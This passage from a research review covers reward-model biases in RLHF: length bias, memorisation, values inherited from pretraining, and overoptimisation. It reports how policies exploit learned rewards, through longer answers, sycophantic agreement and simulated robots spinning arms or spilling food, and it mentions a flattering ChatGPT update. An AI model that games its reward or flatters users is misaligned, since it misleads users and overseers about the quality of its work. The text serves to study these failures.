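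Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small number of easy preference pairs, in which the longer response wins, may have a disproportionate influence on training. A likely reason is that the easy pairs all push the weight on length in the same direction, while the hard pairs push the model in many directions that partly cancel. Larger gradients can't explain the influence, because a pair's gradient shrinks once the model ranks it correctly with confidence.

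Gradient starvation fits these results less well. A pair with a confidence of zero has the same gradient factor, ½, as it had at the start of training. Most pairs were therefore still contributing to the gradient, but the models did not learn a feature that explained them.

This supports the claim that reward models rely on easy examples, but it doesn't establish that they learned length before other features. The analysis averages over four passes, which obscures the order of events within them, and it omits the first pass, when a highly available feature would probably have its earliest effect. The reward models that Singhal and colleagues used to train policies were trained for only one or two passes in total.

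### Balancing the data and adding random pairs

A correlation between score and length doesn't by itself show that the imbalance in the data caused it. Singhal and colleagues tested this by changing the data and training new reward models.

Length balancing removed pairs until the longer response won as often as it lost at each size of length difference. Random pairing enlarged the dataset by 25% with new pairs, in which a response that had originally lost was marked as chosen over a winning response to a different prompt. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation of its scores with length.

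| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing nearly eliminated the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, which is good evidence that the imbalance had caused it. But on WebGPT, the balanced model was barely better than chance. The original model may have relied mostly on length, although balancing also left less training data.

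On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. This is surprising given the equilibrium equation from Moya and colleagues, in which the average product of the score difference and the length difference is proportional to the average length difference. Balancing makes the average length difference roughly zero, so scores should not rise with length in the training pairs.

One possible explanation is that Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation on newly generated outputs. In the RLCD data, a model can learn to recognise text generated from an instruction to be unhelpful. Among ordinary outputs, the longer ones may look least like that text and so score higher. Score differences on RLCD may also have been too large for the equation to be accurate. Singhal and colleagues conclude only that the bias may be harder to eliminate in the RLCD data.

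Random pairing was meant to make the reward model more robust in general, but it also reduced the correlation by between a third and a half without reducing accuracy. The new pairs reward relevance to the prompt, which gives the model another easy feature to learn. They may also slightly counter the preference for length, because their chosen responses were the rejected ones in the original pairs, which tend to be shorter.

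A third method, training on about half of the pairs, selected by their confidence, reduced accuracy on all three datasets. It also did little to stop the models from favouring length, leaving correlations of 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD.

Using a larger model didn't solve the problem of low accuracy either, since reward models based on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate. But not all reward models of this kind prefer longer responses. Singhal and colleagues also trained one on comparisons of how harmless responses were, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, which is unsurprising because a short refusal is usually harmless.

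### How much of the policy's gain came from length

Singhal and colleagues then used the original reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Average output length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Rewards rose too, but a reward model that favours length would score longer outputs higher even if nothing else had changed.

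To separate the two, they calculated the non-length reward gain. They grouped the outputs from before and after PPO by length, in 20-token ranges. Within each group, they subtracted the average reward before training from the average reward after it. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences, with more weight on groups with more outputs. A policy that had learned only to write longer outputs would have a non-length gain of zero.

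On WebGPT, reward rose by 0.82 points, of which 0.02 points (2%) came from something other than length. The non-length share was 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD.

The WebGPT figure is less certain than it looks, because few outputs from before and after training had similar lengths. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, the average WebGPT output grew to only 120 tokens, which made the comparison easier, and the share was 15.1%. The Stack policy was already writing close to the maximum length before PPO, so it couldn't gain much by writing more.

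The non-length share doesn't measure real improvement, because it includes gains from any other shortcut, such as formatting, and the length share may include useful content that made the outputs longer.

### Training on length alone

If most of the reward gain comes from length, a policy trained only to reach a certain length might do as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this with the reward 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when the output has L tokens. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, they drew eight outputs from the starting model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

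| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight outputs | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The two kinds of PPO had almost the same win rates. With 500 prompts per dataset, sampling error alone is about 2 percentage points, so the differences are little evidence that either kind is better.

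The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may favour length themselves. This could inflate the win rates of both policies. But it can't fully explain the success of the length reward, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight outputs was longer on average than the length-trained policy's outputs, yet did much worse.

Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty may be responsible. A policy can easily reach a target length by repeating a sentence, but this moves it far from the starting model, so the penalty may push it towards more descriptive answers instead. Without the penalty, the length-trained policy wrote longer outputs on WebGPT and RLCD, and its win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

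A policy can therefore improve under this kind of evaluation even when its reward contains no information about correctness. The learned reward models may still have contained some, since both policies were compared with the starting model and a direct comparison might show a difference between them.

### Attempts to keep outputs short

Singhal and colleagues also tried changing PPO while keeping the original reward models. They strengthened the KL penalty, penalised length, standardised the rewards, and replaced overlong outputs during training. Compared with standard PPO, these changes usually shortened outputs and always lowered the reward, but outputs were never as short as before training. Penalising length and replacing long outputs often prevented the reward from rising at all. *Reward Bias Substitution* found that length penalties can also redirect the policy towards other spurious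 features.

Some of the extra length was unnecessary. With standardised rewards, WebGPT outputs averaged 128 tokens instead of 230, and the judges still preferred them to the outputs of standard PPO 49% of the time.

Changing the reward model's training data had less consistent effects. On Stack, the policy trained with the length-balanced reward model averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO, and won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. On RLCD, balancing reduced the average only from 94 to 82 tokens, and the policy won 44%. Random pairing weakened the correlation between score and length on RLCD, but the resulting policy averaged 112 tokens, more than standard PPO.

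A weaker correlation with length in the reward model thus doesn't guarantee a smaller effect on the policy. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives another example from HH-RLHF. Its reward model based on Alpaca, a version of Llama that follows instructions, had a correlation of only about 0.18 with length, yet PPO made Alpaca's outputs 34% longer. For BLOOMZ, another open model, the correlation was 0.39, but the outputs grew by only 2%. The two policies started from different models, so factors other than the reward may explain the difference.

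DPO also increased length in all three settings that Singhal and colleagues studied. The average rose to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD.

### Measurements from 2026

Newer reward models appear to favour length much less. *One Bias After Another* tested four recent reward models on 64 responses to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length ranged from −0.06 to 0.13. Developers have since curated training data to reduce the preference for length, and some reward models now penalise verbosity.

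The improvement since 2023 is probably smaller than the drop from 0.55–0.72 suggests. The 2023 DeBERTa model had a correlation of only 0.17 in the same test, so differences in the prompts and in the model that wrote the responses must account for part of the drop. The old and new models differed more clearly on school maths problems, where the DeBERTa model's correlation was 0.30 and the others were all within 0.03 of zero.

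Pooling responses to different prompts gives much higher correlations. On the benchmark RewardBench2, the recent models' scores had rank correlations with length of 0.27 to 0.47, and the DeBERTa model's scores had a correlation of 0.61. These figures also reflect differences between prompts; for example, some questions have answers that are both longer and higher-scoring. A policy can't choose its prompt, so the correlation within prompts is a better guide to what optimisation will reward.

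Policies can still learn to write much longer outputs when they train against a fixed reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) learned a reward from expert responses. When the reward stayed fixed, the average output grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the reward eventually ranked the policy's outputs above the experts' responses. When the researchers kept updating the reward during training, the average output grew from 553 to only 648 tokens, and judges preferred this policy to the fixed-reward one in 84.2% of direct comparisons. Updating probably helped because the reward model could learn from the overlong outputs as they appeared. The reward wasn't learned from preference pairs, so the result shows a risk of optimising a fixed learned reward more than a continuing bias in preference data.

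Replacing the reward model with a list of criteria may not prevent the problem. In the lists studied in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of these criteria to meeting 42.5%, while becoming longer and making more incorrect claims. The paper describes this evidence as correlational, but these criteria do create an incentive to write longer answers, because adding a point can satisfy another criterion.

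## What reward models memorise and what they inherit from pretraining

A reward model can rank a training pair correctly because it has learned a general rule, such as a preference for longer answers, or because it has memorised that pair. Singhal and colleagues measured confidence only on pairs the models had trained on, so their measurements can't distinguish between these two explanations. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) compares how reward models score the same pair with and without training on it.

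### Measuring memorisation

Counterfactual memorisation is the average probability that models trained on a pair give to the human's actual choice, minus the average for models that never saw the pair. If those averages are 90% and 40%, the pair's counterfactual memorisation is 0.5. A pair with averages of 95% and 90% scores only 0.05, because the models would have ranked it correctly without training on it.

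For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the data, with each pair appearing in 20 of the subsets. The researchers split the data by user, so no model trained on some of a person's choices and was tested on the rest. All the models started from the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

The first dataset, PRISM, has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 people, who rated each response from 1 to 100. Responses at the start of a conversation came from a pool of 21 chatbots. The second dataset, the English part of Community Alignment, has 137,000 pairs. Its users picked the best of four responses, all written by the same model.

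The researchers labelled every response with 84 features, such as length, emotion and whether it complied with the request, and added what the datasets recorded about users and chatbots. They then trained a small neural network to predict performance on each pair from how the two responses' features differed. To divide each prediction among the features, they used Shapley values, which average how much the prediction changes when one feature is added to different combinations of the others. The table gives the average size of the contribution from each of five groups of features.

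| Feature group | PRISM, trained | PRISM, held out | Community, trained | Community, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of human preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot that wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| User's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The network accounted for 56% of the variation in performance on trained pairs in PRISM and 63% in Community Alignment. For held-out pairs, it accounted for 52% and 38%. The figures for memorisation were lower, at 39% and 33%, partly because each held-out average comes from only five models. The features' contributions are associations, so they don't show that a feature caused a pair to be memorised.

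Verhoeven and colleagues also trained the reward models for three passes over the data to study memorisation, although held-out accuracy was best after one. By the end, it had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer who stops earlier would probably see less memorisation. Model size mattered less, since a smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

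### Memorising the easy pairs

On PRISM pairs the models had trained on, performance rose steadily with the margin of human preference, the gap between the user's ratings of the two responses. On held-out pairs, the margin made almost no difference unless it was extreme. Training therefore made the models more confident about the wide-margin pairs they saw, without teaching them to recognise similar pairs elsewhere. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, arguing that a good reward model would handle obvious pairs with general rules and save memorisation for close or controversial ones.

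Neither dataset tests this cleanly. For PRISM, the researchers included the human margin in the training loss, which is meant to produce larger score gaps where people's preferences are stronger, so the loss was designed to produce some of the extra confidence.

For Community Alignment, the loss did not include the margin, which was instead estimated from how different users chose between the same responses. A small margin means that users disagreed. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't match both sides' preferences, so its performance on such pairs must be lower, however it allocates its memory. Repeated prompts were also uncommon, because users received a prewritten prompt only about 2% of the time.

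The Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero, so a model can still lower it by widening a margin that is already large. Raising the chosen response's lead from 2 points to 4 cuts the loss on a pair from 0.13 to 0.02. If the model instead ranks a pair wrongly by 2 points, making the two scores equal cuts the loss much more, from 2.13 to 0.69. But a single change to the weights that raises the lead from 2 points to 4 on 14 easy pairs lowers the total loss by more than making the scores equal on the one misranked pair. Easy pairs are more likely to share a feature that lets one change widen all their margins.

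The size of each pair's update also matters. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show that the update to a reward model's final layer is proportional to the product of the probability the model gives to the wrong outcome and the distance between the two responses in the model's internal state. Under a smoothness assumption, the same product sets an upper limit on the update to the rest of the network.

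Suppose a reward model ranks one pair of responses correctly by 1 point and another wrongly by 1 point. It gives the wrong ranking a probability of 0.27 for the first pair and 0.73 for the second, so the second pair should matter more in training. But if the model's representations of the two responses are five times as far apart in the first pair, that pair changes the final layer's weights almost twice as much.

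On the benchmark RewardBench, pairs that test reasoning had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Many of these pairs contain two nearly identical solutions, one with an error. Pairs about safety, where one response refuses and the other complies, were much further apart.

To test the effect of distance, Xie and colleagues weighted each pair in inverse proportion to its distance. In four combinations of base model and dataset, accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points, and most of the newly correct rankings were on pairs with small distances. Average accuracy rose by less than 2 points. When they instead added human margins to the loss, much as Verhoeven and colleagues did for PRISM, accuracy on reasoning fell by about 2 points for both base models they tried.

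These results make it plausible that distance helps explain why reward models memorise easy pairs. But Verhoeven and colleagues didn't measure distances, and two responses can be far apart internally even if the user barely prefers one of them.

### Recognising who wrote the response

In PRISM, the chatbot that wrote each response was the strongest predictor of memorisation. The reward models received only the text, but each chatbot has its own style. The ranking of the 21 chatbots by average reward was close to their ranking by human ratings, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85.

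The reward models did substantially worse on held-out pairs when a response from a usually popular chatbot lost to one from a less popular chatbot. The drop was only moderate on pairs they had trained on, which suggests that they memorised these upsets as exceptions. When both responses came from the same chatbot, so its identity couldn't help, performance on trained pairs was also substantially lower.

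Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models learned to associate a chatbot's mannerisms with preference. This would be a serious shortcut, because a policy could copy a popular chatbot's style without matching the quality of its answers. But better chatbots also write better answers, so a reward model that judged only quality would rank the chatbots in much the same order. It would also do worst on upsets (comparisons that the weaker chatbot wins), some of which are noise in the ratings. One could separate style from quality by rewriting a weak chatbot's answers in a strong one's style and checking whether their rewards rise.

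Community Alignment rules out this shortcut because one model generated all its responses. In this dataset, only the margin mattered more than the user's background, which mattered mainly because the reward models performed poorly on held-out data from people with no education beyond secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and others in English proficiency or topics. Almost all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, so the researchers think the reward models memorised a trace of how the data was collected. Noisier labels from that round could produce the same result, since a model can fit random choices only by memorising them.

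One recommendation is to test reward models on chatbots and groups of users that are absent from the training data. An ordinary held-out set contains the same chatbots and recruitment rounds as the training data, so a model that detects them can score well without measuring quality.

### Length and compliance in unseen pairs

In PRISM, length and complexity had more than twice as much influence on held-out pairs as on trained ones. Reward models usually ranked a pair correctly without having seen it if the chosen response was longer, but often had to memorise the pair if the chosen response was shorter. The most heavily memorised pairs included many where the user had chosen a very brief response, sometimes a single word.

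Similarly, held-out performance was better when the user chose the response that complied with the request and worse when the user chose a refusal. Sycophancy had little influence overall. Held-out performance was lower when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question, so these reward models did not reward that behaviour by default.

Verhoeven and colleagues describe the results for length and compliance as overgeneralisation. The evidence shows that the reward models apply these features to unseen pairs, but not that they apply them too much. Any rule that is right more often than not, even a justified one, will help on the pairs that follow it and leave the exceptions to be memorised. Showing that the models rely too much on these features would require comparing their reliance with how much the features' predictive power justifies, as Hermann and colleagues did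 for images.

The evidence on length is also weaker in Community Alignment. Longer chosen responses were associated with better held-out performance when the researchers measured length in tokens, but with slightly worse performance when they measured it in sentences. A single model wrote all the responses, so length may have been a less useful clue than in PRISM, where some chatbots write much longer responses than others.

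### What a reward model starts with

A reward model starts as a language model that has learned from vast amounts of text. Before it is trained on any comparisons, its internal state already encodes differences in language, tone and many kinds of content. How easily a feature can be read from this state affects whether fine-tuning uses it, as Lovering and colleagues found for classifiers.

Pretraining might also influence which answers get high rewards. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten leading open reward models, four based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. They recorded the rewards for many one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

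The researchers turned these rewards into a measure of values using a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. It lists words for agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and for communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). For each reward model and question, the researchers ranked the words by reward and took the median rank of each group. They repeated this for 27 versions of the question about the best thing and 27 versions of the question about the worst.

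When asked for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma ones did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models weren't simply scoring one group of words higher regardless of the question. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

On average, both Gemma and Llama reward models still had more communion than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

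### Tracing the difference to the base models

These ten reward models came from several developers, who may have used different data, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same difference in the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to words from the dictionary as answers. Llama again ranked agency words higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The difference appeared in both the original pretrained versions and the versions trained to follow instructions, so it existed before any preference training.

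The researchers also treated the log ratio of the two language models' probabilities as an implicit reward, as in DPO. In this case, the reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw log ratio overweights words that neither model would use. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, the log ratio is 6.9, even though neither is likely to use it. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities.

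With this correction, "Freedom" scored highest of all the tokens, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 tested pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so using larger models may not solve the problem.

### The same comparisons on different base models

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, starting from the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used the same comparisons and training settings for both, so any consistent difference must come from the starting models.

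With about 77,000 training comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. It narrowed over the next few thousand steps and stabilised about a third of the way through training, but did not close. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy".

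The researchers then trained reward models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the data grew, and offsetting it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, but steps alone probably don't explain the improvement, because the gap in the Skywork run stopped shrinking long before training ended.

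This amount of data doesn't close the gap for every base model. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and its gap with the other two remained after 106,000 comparisons. On Skywork, the gap seemed to widen during training.

A gap also remained in the Generalizable Reward Models, a family that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. These models keep the part of the language model that predicts words, and their training includes a term that preserves the language model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may also preserve the language model's biases. So a large dataset doesn't guarantee that the gap will close, but we can't infer from this result how much data an ordinary reward model would need to close it.

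It is still unclear how a language model's word probabilities affect the scores of a reward model built from it. One possibility is that chosen responses tend to be more plausible than rejected ones, so training rewards plausibility, and base models differ in which answers they treat as plausible.

The comparisons may also provide very little information about this choice, since few preference pairs test whether love is better than freedom. The experiments may therefore overstate how much the base model still influences scores on questions that the data covers well. One-word answers are also an unusual test for reward models that mostly score whole paragraphs.

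### Telling the two sources apart

A bias learned from the training comparisons should change when the comparisons change, and it should appear in different base models trained on the same data. A bias inherited from pretraining should differ between base models even when the data is the same. It should also be visible early in reward model training, and ideally in the base model's probabilities. Four experiments varied the comparisons, the base model, or both.

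| Experiment | Base model | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, length balancing on WebGPT | Fixed | Varied | Correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 |
| Zhang and colleagues, added pairs with bold text | Fixed | Varied | Preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88.0% |
| Christian and colleagues, agency and communion | Varied | Fixed within each comparison | Gap between base models narrowed, and sometimes remained |
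| Itzhak and colleagues, cognitive biases | Varied | Varied | Models with the same base had more similar biases |

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied ordinary language models, not reward models. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number in the question.

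Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same pretrained base resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data, and that the random seed had only a small effect. They trained only a small set of added weights, as Christian and colleagues did for their own reward models, and this may have kept the models close to their pretrained base. However, Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned in full.

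Reward models' preferences about length and formatting seem to come mainly from the comparisons they are trained on, because relatively small changes to the comparisons had large effects when the base model was fixed. Their preferences for agency or communion depend more on the base model, at least up to about 100,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues found that using Skywork or Unified Feedback made little difference, but neither dataset was designed to favour one set of values. Comparisons that consistently rewarded agency might override the base model's influence with far fewer examples.

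Changing the base model may not reveal a bias that all the candidates share. If every available language model had learned from pretraining that detailed answers are more fitting, the bias would appear whichever one was used, and would seem to come from the reward model's training data.

Varying both would also help explain why length balancing worked for Singhal and colleagues on WebGPT and Stack but not on RLCD. All three reward models had the same base, so an inherited preference for long answers can't be the whole explanation. Training several base models on the original and balanced versions of RLCD, then scoring the same outputs with all of them, would show whether it contributes.

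## Cases where optimising the learned reward went wrong

When Singhal and colleagues optimised policies against reward models that favoured length, the answers mainly got longer. In other cases, simulated robots failed at their tasks, ChatGPT began to talk about goblins, and an update to ChatGPT flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### Why optimisation makes a small error large

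Preference pairs test a reward model only on the kinds of response they contain. Optimisation moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that the reward model overrates. The reward in the earlier example gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 point for every hundred words, so a policy that learns to write 2,000 words gets 20 points for length, ten times what it can get for being correct. If no training answer had more than 500 words, training never corrected the reward model's score for a 2,000-word answer.

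Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculated how much a behaviour spreads when a policy reaches the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient β. The change in the behaviour's frequency on a given prompt is

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

Here g is 1 for responses with the behaviour and 0 for the rest, and the covariance and average are over the starting model's responses. The behaviour becomes more common if e^(r/β) is higher on average for responses that have it than for those that don't.

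Suppose that 5% of responses contain a certain phrase, and that the reward model gives these responses 0.2 extra points but otherwise scores them like the rest. If two responses are equally good and only one contains the phrase, its predicted chance of winning rises only from 50% to 55%. After optimisation with a KL penalty coefficient β, the phrase appears in 6% of responses if β is 1, in 28% if β is 0.1, and in 74% if β is 0.05.

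A few very high scores can affect the result of optimisation more than the average score does. Suppose that answers correcting a mistaken user all score 0.2, while 99% of the answers agreeing with the user score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Corrections have the higher average, and optimising with β at 10 makes agreement slightly rarer, but optimising with β at 1 doubles the odds of agreement. Best-of-N selection also favours the highest scores. With 16 candidates, a response at the 99th percentile of reward becomes about 14 times as likely as under the starting model, and a median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

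To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N selection chose sycophantic answers more often on those questions and less often on the others. The researchers had measured the average scores on responses from a different model, so this result did not follow automatically from them.

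The policy's real performance often improves before it gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgment. Its "gold" scores supplied the labels for training smaller reward models, and the researchers then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score was approximately

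d(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted to each experiment. According to the first formula, the gain disappears completely at four times the KL divergence where it peaks. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well up to 60,000.

Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in quality. Suppose the model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and noise accounts for a fifth of the variance. Then four-fifths of any gain in score is real, so quality keeps rising. A shortcut that stops tracking quality at extreme values could cause a fall, but the experiment didn't identify what the policies had exploited.

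A KL penalty did not prevent the problem either. At a given distance from the starting model, policies had the same gold score with or without the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence, where M is the number of comparisons. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, and by this rule ten times as many would allow only about 9% more gain. The formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. But the theory assumes that the quality of each response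 is independent of the others, so it covers errors caused by too little information, not shortcuts, which more data of the same kind may not remove.

A good correlation between the learned reward and the true one does not guarantee safety, because the correlation depends on which policy produced the outputs. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives the example of average speed in simulated traffic. Average speed tracks short commutes when cars drive as people do, but a policy optimised for speed produced worse results than typical human driving. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy and ending with less true reward than the starting policy achieved. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) studied hand-designed rewards and found hacking even where the proxy and true rewards remained positively correlated.

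### Robots with accurate reward models

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, the robot arm scratches a spot on a person's arm.

Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories, or records of the robot's states and actions. They generated the trajectories by mixing different amounts of random action into a skilled policy's behaviour. They then trained a reward model on the pairs, one policy on the learned reward, and another on the true reward. Return is the total reward over a trajectory.

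| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of policy trained on learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success of policy trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| True return of policy trained on learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return of policy trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
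| Learned return of policy trained on learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return of policy trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that, in all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher score than the better one, so poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failures.

In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force used. The reward model also received distractor features, such as joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Joint speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data, and the model gave it a small positive weight. The policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The weight on speed had little effect on the test pairs, where speeds were moderate, but it dominated the learned reward at the extreme speeds the policy reached.

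The main error in Feeding involved a feature that should affect the reward. In the training data, the robot nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further that way usually brought it closer. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the policy then moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. In Itch Scratching, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles while keeping the tip near the itch.

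Removing all the distractors from Reacher greatly improved the policy, and performance got worse almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing them did not help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was a legitimate one. In Itch Scratching, even removing distractors, adding data and enlarging the model didn't produce a policy that could scratch. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues gave the reward model an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. The model could already have worked this out from its position and force measurements, but only by combining several of them. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the intended feature was predictive but not very available.

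### Noise, model size and hidden information

Tien and colleagues also simulated four kinds of imperfect rater. Some chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, some gave less weight to early events, some skipped pairs where both trajectories were poor, and some gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high under all four, but the policies got much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

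The researchers compared the learned rewards with the true reward using EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations. In Feeding, they tested one reward model trained on the random raters' noisy labels and another trained on perfect labels. The noisy-label model was closer to the true reward over the situations in the training data (0.136, against 0.165 for the perfect-label model) but further from it over the situations that policies reached during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130), so a developer who checked only the training situations would have picked the wrong model.

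A larger reward model could have the same problem. A model with three layers of 256 units was closer to the true reward than a smaller one in the training situations (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it in the situations that policies reached (0.707 against 0.598). Larger models led to steadily better policies only in Feeding with the largest dataset. With the smallest datasets, they tended to make policies worse.

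Hiding information from the reward model caused a more complete failure. When the reward model for Feeding could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and only 4.0% of attempts succeeded. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food either, so the missing information was necessary for learning what the preferences were about but not for performing the task. With full information, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time in this comparison, against 60.3% in the main experiment, which suggests that results for Feeding vary considerably with the training set-up.

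Two attempts to repair the learned rewards failed. The first penalised policies for entering situations that a second network judged unlike the training data. This made the policies worse, apparently because they learned to exploit errors in the second network as well. In the second, the researchers repeatedly collected new trajectories from the current policy, labelled them and updated the reward model. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy was still poor. They describe this experiment as preliminary, and ten new trajectories per round may have been too few given the size of the existing dataset.

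### Later work on reward confusion

Reward confusion also occurs in much simpler settings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid worlds with deliberate spurious correlations. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In the recorded data, agents tend to go to the goal and stop there, so still water predicts success. A reward model can learn to reward still water, which an agent can produce by stopping anywhere.

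Chen and colleagues' remedy, IMPEC, makes better use of a limited number of questions to the rater. It trains a network that represents its own uncertainty, then selects the trajectory whose rank would give the most information about the reward. The rater compares this trajectory with others until it can be placed in an ordered list. Its place implies further preferences without more questions, because if A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C.

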